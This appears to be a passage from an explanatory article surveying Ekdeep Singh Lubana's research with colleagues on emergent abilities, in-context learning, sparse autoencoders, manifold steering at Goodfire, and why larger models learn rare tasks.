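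Since more training reveals more links, the turning point should grow with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double the training needed. In the experiments, the turning point for matching descriptions to entities followed this prediction. The turning point for unscrambling instead grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times the training. That power rose to nearly 2 when the team doubled the number of entities. Lubana and colleagues had no explanation for the unscrambling results. Their theory predicts when the model learns which words belong together, but not when it can use that knowledge in another task.

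### Are the jumps real?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that emergent abilities come from the choice of metric. An all-or-nothing score stays near zero until a model is almost right, while a score that gives partial credit shows steady progress. The small blue triangles could illustrate this, since adding the accuracies for shape, colour and size gives a fairly smooth curve and multiplying them gives a jump. Okawa and colleagues considered the smooth curve, rather than the jump, misleading, because a model that produces a small red triangle when asked for a small blue one has failed the request, even though it got the shape and size right.

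Lubana and colleagues objected that partial credit can ignore what a task is about. For example, digit-by-digit scoring treats 22 and 11 as equally wrong answers to 10 + 11, although 22 is much closer to 21. Their stronger evidence is that the loss, a continuous measure, fell abruptly when their model learned which verbs fit. All-or-nothing scoring cannot account for that change.

This defence is weakest where the percolation theory applies. When the model began matching descriptions to new entities, the loss dipped only slightly, and accuracy went from flat to climbing steadily. Percolation predicts this bend rather than a jump, because the large cluster grows continuously from nothing once the threshold is passed. The metric account and the percolation account can therefore both be right about different curves. Work on in-context learning in 2024 and 2025 added the complication that a smooth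 training loss can hide an abrupt change on new data.

### Four ways to continue a sequence

In-context learning occurs when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Park, Lubana and colleagues studied it with Markov chains in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). A Markov chain moves among a set of states, and the odds of each next state depend only on the current one. The team trained two-layer transformers on sequences from between 4 and 2,048 ten-state chains, without labels showing which chain a sequence came from. Park and Lubana had arrived at the set-up independently.

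There are four natural ways to predict the next state:

| | From how often each state occurs | From how often one state follows another |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh up the training chains by how well they match the prompt | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |
| Estimate the odds from the prompt alone | Unigram inference | Bigram inference |

A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the transformers' predictions almost exactly. Bigram retrieval works best on the training chains and bigram inference on new ones. With 64 training chains, the weight shifted first to bigram inference and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to bigram retrieval. Performance on the training chains changed smoothly throughout, while performance on new chains improved suddenly and then got worse. Park and colleagues had fitted the weights only to training chains, but the weighted average still predicted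 both changes on new ones.

This explains why in-context learning can fade if training goes on long enough, as Aaditya Singh and colleagues observed in 2023. Retrieval gives a lower training loss, so it eventually takes over. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many training chains before bigram inference appeared, presumably because it had more room to memorise them. Lubana, posting as Singh (2025), added that an attention pattern for counting pairs forms and later disappears, so training can remove a component that is no longer useful. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, the old mechanism usually survived.

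### Words that change place

These models, like the letter-counters in the fine-tuning work, are open to the objection that they are tiny. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a 4-by-4 grid and gave the model the list of words visited on a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. The model's next word was correct if it was a neighbour of the last word in the list.

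As the list grew longer, the words' average activations came to form a grid as well, when plotted along their two main directions of variation. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer and almost opposite each other in a later one, as their places on the ring required. To measure the change without relying on plots, the researchers computed

E = Σ A‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

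over all pairs of words, where h is a word's average activation and A is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low E means that neighbours on the grid are also neighbours inside the model. E reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Giving every word the same activation would also make E small, but the plots rule that out, and copying neighbours from earlier in the list did not account for the accuracy curve.

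Established meanings were harder to displace. When the days of the week were arranged in a scrambled ring, the usual Monday-to-Sunday order still dominated the model's activations, and the scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth directions. But with enough context, the model followed the scrambled order.

### Fit against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Daniel Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied why a model first learns a strategy that also works on new tasks, even when memorising the training tasks gives a lower loss. They used "rational analysis", an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to data under limited resources. Wurgaft and co-author Noah Goodman are at Stanford, where Goodman works in both psychology and computer science.

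Their simplest task uses urns, each with its own mixture of coloured balls. The model receives a sequence of balls drawn from one of D training urns and predicts the next. A memorising predictor, M, uses the known mixtures of the D urns to infer which one is in use. A generalising predictor, G, allows for any mixture and relies mainly on counts of the balls so far. The other two tasks are fitting noisy linear relationships and labelling items, and each has its own versions of M and G.

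Wurgaft and colleagues treated the transformer's prediction as a weighted average:

prediction = wM + (1 − w)G, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps and L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks. K is the predictor's complexity, which the team estimated as the size of the smallest file they could get by compressing the code and data it needs. The first term of η is the evidence for memorising, which builds up at a slowing rate, and the second is a penalty for complexity. M has to store every urn, so its penalty grows with D.

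In an example with invented numbers, γ is 1, α is 0.5, the gap in loss is 0.2 and the complexity penalty is 10. After 900 steps, η is 30 × 0.2 − 10 = −4, and memorising has a weight of 0.02. The two predictors have equal weight at 2,500 steps, and memorising has a weight of 0.98 after 4,900. If the penalty is 20, they have equal weight at 10,000 steps, so doubling the penalty quadruples the number of steps needed. When there are so many urns that M and G give nearly the same predictions, the loss gap shrinks towards zero and the model may never switch to memorising.

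Only α, β and γ are free. For each task, the team fitted them to some of the conditions in 11 training runs, then used them to predict the transformer's outputs in the rest, without access to the network's parameters. They repeated this with different model widths, prompt lengths and task sizes, for 72 sets of results in all. The predictions were very close, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear relationships, an average rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and average agreement of 0.92 for labelling.

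The formula also predicted that the time before memorising takes over would grow faster than the number of urns. It did, although the last two switches the team observed departed from the predicted times. Wider networks had a smaller β, so they penalised complexity less and memorised sooner. Evidence accumulates gradually, but behaviour changes fastest near the point where the two predictors are level. This matters for the argument about metrics because it means a smooth process can produce a quick change that isn't caused by the scoring rule.

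Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen tasks with only two serious strategies, had modelled behaviour only on sequences from the training tasks, and had assumed a simple relation between compressed file size and what is hard for a transformer. Other researchers have questioned whether strategies only compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model that settled on a hybrid of memorised and in-context learning, and reports that cooperation between strategies may be what lets in-context learning appear. A weighted average of two fixed predictors has no term for one strategy helping another to form.

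## Sparse autoencoders, neural geometry and the move to Goodfire, 2024–2026

In most of the Harvard experiments, the researchers designed the training data, so they knew which concepts a model had to learn. Nobody has a list of the concepts a large language model learns, and from about 2023 many interpretability researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would provide one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

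A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites each activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

z = g(Wx + b), x ≈ Dz

The columns of D are the directions, z holds their weights, and g sets most of the weights to zero. Training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

where R is a penalty that grows with the number or size of the weights in use. The dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so there are many ways to write the same activation, and the penalty favours short ones. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation (4, 3) is 4 of the first plus 3 of the second, or simply 5 of the third.

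Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by reading the inputs that activate it. In language models they have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept has its own direction and that distance along it measures how strongly the concept is present.

### Each design finds what it assumes

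Lubana coauthored *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) with Menon, Krueger and colleagues. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models that had learned artificial languages, including one of matched brackets and one of simplified English. Many features were interpretable, but the results depended heavily on the training settings, and some features that tracked a property of the input had no effect on the model's computation. The team argued that SAE training should reward causal effect directly, and made a preliminary attempt at this. Posting as Singh, Lubana announced in December 2024 that the paper had won a best-paper award at a NeurIPS workshop. He related its findings to older research on autoencoders, which had already documented similar limits. A 2026 paper on his ACL Anthology page reports that steering one feature often changes several concepts, even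 in idealised settings.

In *Projecting Assumptions* (NeurIPS 2025), Sai Sumedh Hindupur, Lubana, Thomas Fel and Demba Ba, all then at Harvard, proposed a reason why SAEs miss some concepts. The first three shared first authorship. In an SAE, the function g determines the region of activation space where a feature switches on. They argued that for a feature to stand for one concept, this region has to match the region where the model represents the concept.

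| Design | Weights it keeps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All positive ones | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold | The same |
| TopK | The k largest | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of dimensions |

Real concepts can break these assumptions. Earlier researchers had found that truth lies roughly along one line in some models, while the days of the week form a circle, which requires a plane. A TopK SAE uses the same number of features for every input, so it cannot adapt to both. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number, but they cannot isolate a concept with a curved boundary.

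Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on synthetic data, on model activations arranged to have known concepts, and on natural datasets. Each design missed concepts that did not fit its assumptions. Their own design, SpaDE, switches features on according to an activation's distance from learned points, and it found concepts that the others missed. They did not present it as a universal replacement, because they argue that no design can be one. To choose the right SAE, a researcher must therefore already know something about how the model arranges its concepts, even though SAEs are meant to reveal that arrangement.

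Fel, Ba and Lubana also worked on two other SAE designs. Archetypal SAE, which ML Anthology lists under ICML 2025, builds each dictionary direction from a weighted average of real activations, so that repeated training runs give similar dictionaries. Their matching-pursuit SAE, developed with Valérie Costa and Bahareh Tolooshams, picks features one at a time, choosing each to account for what the previous ones missed.

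In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), Fel, Lubana, Ba and colleagues questioned whether concepts are directions at all, and suggested that they may be regions instead. They studied DINO, a vision model. Each of its attention heads outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the model adds up the heads' outputs. An activation could therefore be a sum of positions in several regions, for example near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures.

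### The move to Goodfire

Lubana last posted on Bluesky under his Harvard profile on 6 August 2025. The earliest paper to list him at Goodfire came out that November, so he probably moved between August and November, although profiles can be out of date. No document gives the exact date or his reason for moving.

Goodfire develops tools for inspecting and changing the inside of AI models. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire (2025) reported raising $50 million less than a year after its founding, in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. It has since launched Silico, a platform for finding and correcting unwanted behaviour in models. Goodfire had also worked on the method Lubana was criticising, and announced open-source SAEs for two Llama models on its blog in January 2025.

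Lubana's job title at Goodfire is not on record. He publishes with the company's fundamental research group, often as a senior author, and was the second author of the post that opened its 2026 series on neural geometry. The latest dated evidence that he works there is *Why Larger Models Learn More*, by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), which Goodfire posted on 1 June 2026. In the abstract for *Bayes-ed* (Lubana, 2026), a talk he gave at Stanford in February 2026, he wrote that interpretability had produced many attempts that were "often heuristic" and that he wanted a framework that would make them precise.

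### Words that depend on earlier words

The November paper applied such a framework to SAEs. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an SAE handles each token's activation separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, worked out what this implies. In Bayesian terms, a penalty R amounts to a prior belief that a set of weights z has a probability proportional to exp(−λR(z)). The training loss adds up one penalty per token, and a sum in the exponent becomes a product of probabilities:

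P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Under this prior, the features active at one token carry no information about those at the next, and the spread of active features is the same at the 300th token as at the third.

Lubana and colleagues tested both assumptions on two pretrained language models. The activations occupied steadily more dimensions as a text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. An artificial signal whose statistics did not change over time occupied a nearly constant number of dimensions.

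Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation in two:

x = Dz_p + Dz_n

An attention step computes the predictable part, z_p, from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. A standard SAE then encodes what remains as the new part, z_n. The sparsity penalty applies only to z_n, so the independence assumption now covers only what is new at each token.

The team trained both methods on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. The methods reconstructed the activations about equally well. The new method had an error of 0.139 on stories and 0.152 on computer code, compared with 0.152 and 0.149 for the best standard SAE. However, their codes captured different things. The researchers separated the activations into slow and fast components and measured how similar each code was to each component, on a scale from 0 to 1.

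| Code | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a combination of earlier tokens will tend to change slowly whatever the model is doing. The other tests are more demanding. In 50 stories with known event boundaries, the predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, while standard SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the SAE codes grouped the words according to the misleading first reading, while the predictable codes followed the correct one.

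The researchers also returned to the word grids from the Harvard work on in-context learning. In the paper's most direct causal test, they replaced the model's last activation with the code for another word on the grid and checked whether its next prediction moved to that word's neighbours. This worked for only four of the nine words with the predictable code, and for none with the other codes.

Training on Llama models also often went wrong, with the new part suddenly taking over and leaving the predictable part unused, until the team changed the new part's SAE design. At a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the predictable part never became dominant. Lubana and colleagues suggested that late layers discard context to select the next word, in which case standard SAEs may suit those layers well. They presented the method as an example that others should improve on, and call it Temporal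 SAE in the version accepted at ICLR 2026.

### Steering around a circle

By 2026 the research had moved from criticising SAEs to studying the shapes they miss. In the opening post of the series, Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Atticus Geiger, Lubana and colleagues called the evidence for curved structure in neural networks "abundant and undeniable". But a curve in a plot may be irrelevant to what a model does, so the researchers also needed evidence that editing along the curve changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

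*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) looked for that evidence in Llama 3.1 8B. Lubana was one of its four senior authors. The team asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The seven days formed a loop in their usual order.

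Steering usually means adding a vector to an activation, which moves it in a straight line from h₀ to h₁:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

Manifold steering instead moves the position u along the fitted curve, and a function s converts each position into an activation:

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Suppose the days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the straight path is only 0.22 from the centre, where the model never places a day. The curved path is still 1 from the centre, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. In the experiments, curved edits moved probability from each day to the next. Straight edits made it jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any day.

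To measure this, the team fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and added up how far each edited output strayed from it. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a path of normal outputs and checking how closely they followed the curve fitted to the activations. In the last two columns, 1 is a perfect match.

| Concept | Deviation, straight edit | Deviation, curved edit | Match to curve, straight line | Match to curve, reverse search |
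|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

On average, curved edits reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8. Both kinds of edit start and end at the same activations, so the gain applies only to the steps between. Some of the gain also comes from the curve's construction, because it passes through the averages for the intermediate days, where outputs should be normal. The reverse search is better evidence because it started from outputs and could have found another route, although the team confined it to 32 of the 64 dimensions in which they had fitted the curve.

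The method also worked on a two-dimensional word grid, where the researchers could change the horizontal position without changing the vertical one. In a small video model of a car in a valley, curved edits moved the car smoothly up the hill, while straight edits blurred it and then made it jump.

Other groups had already found some of these shapes. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported the weekday circle in 2024 and edited it directly, and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark did something similar with a helix for numbers. Their work independently supports the geometry but does not test the 2.8-fold gain. Straight edits do have predictable effects when a concept lies along a line, as Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues found in 2025.

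Denis Sutter and colleagues made a more general objection in 2025, that researchers who may use arbitrarily complex units to explain a network can find explanations that fit but are meaningless. Wurgaft and colleagues replied that fitting curves to naturally occurring activations limits this freedom. They also acknowledged that they had known the order of the days in advance and had studied only single-word answers that name the concept itself. No one has tested whether refusal and sycophancy, the behaviours a developer would most want to steer, have usable shapes.

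### Curves in pieces

For most concepts nobody knows the order in advance, so a practical method has to find the curves by itself. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined whether existing SAEs can help. They began with synthetic mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and found three outcomes as they varied the number of active features:

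- Capture: a small, fixed group of features spans the whole shape and works like a set of coordinates.
- Shattering: each feature covers its own patch, with little overlap.
- Dilution: many partly redundant features cover overlapping patches.

They then trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that the SAEs needed many more features to reconstruct a curve than the curve had dimensions. On the curve for years, some features fired every ten years, following the last digit, while others tracked the decade. The features together still captured the geometry, but no single feature showed it. In Goodfire's example of a curve for words that nearly rhyme with "-ore", none of the automatic labels mentions rhyme, and they include 'Words beginning with "Hor"' and "Human evolutionary history".

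Bhalla and colleagues argued that this explains several known problems with SAEs. Different training runs can divide the same curve in different ways, and strengthening one feature can push an activation off the curve.

To put the pieces back together, they borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets. Each feature i has a state sᵢ, +1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the probability of a pattern is

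P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The h terms account for how often each feature fires. A positive J means that two features tend to fire together, and a negative J means that they tend to exclude each other, as features for neighbouring patches of a curve may do. Grouping features with strong couplings of either sign recovered known shapes for temperature and colour, and revealed a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. Comparing the features' directions, as earlier researchers had done, did not separate the groups, but this comparison covered only nine features from three concepts.

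The researchers call the procedure a workaround because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* says that SAEs remain useful for breaking down activations and that the researchers were developing designs specifically for finding curves. A July 2026 post on "block-sparse featurizers" for vision models followed.

### What a larger model adds

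*Why Larger Models Learn More* returns to the subject of the Harvard papers on emergence. Huang and colleagues, with Lubana as last author, looked for tasks that a small model fails to learn however long it trains, even though it has room for them. They started with simple networks trained on a mixture of tasks, each made up of several features. A feature's usefulness is

u = πλ

where π is how often its task appears and λ is how much the feature contributes to that task. The best network of width N keeps the N most useful features. Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and has features with λ = 1, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.06, while a rare task makes up 8% and has one feature with λ = 1. The usefulness scores are about 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06 for the common task and 0.08 for the rare one. A network of width 3 spends everything on the common task. At width 4 it also learns the rare task,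 before the common task's last detail.

Width also affects how well networks retain what they learn. When the researchers withheld a rare task and then reintroduced it in bursts, narrow networks learned a little from each burst but forgot it before the next, because updates for common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those updates were weak and learning on the rare task could accumulate. The forgetting in narrow networks resembles what Lubana had studied at Michigan, but it happens within a single training run.

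The team tested the account by pretraining open OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary text at controlled rates, and only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often interfered with the direction needed for the inserted comparison task, with an average similarity of 0.10. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was below 0.0001.

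The claim that more data cannot close the gap is less secure than these results. It relies partly on extending fitted scaling curves to infinite data, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such curves may not hold that far. They did not test larger or much longer-trained language models, and in the OLMo runs they varied how often a task appeared but not its complexity. They present their account as complementary to explanations based on what a model can express or how efficiently it uses data. If their account is right, a developer who wants a model to learn a particular rare task may do better to add examples of it than to pay for a larger model.
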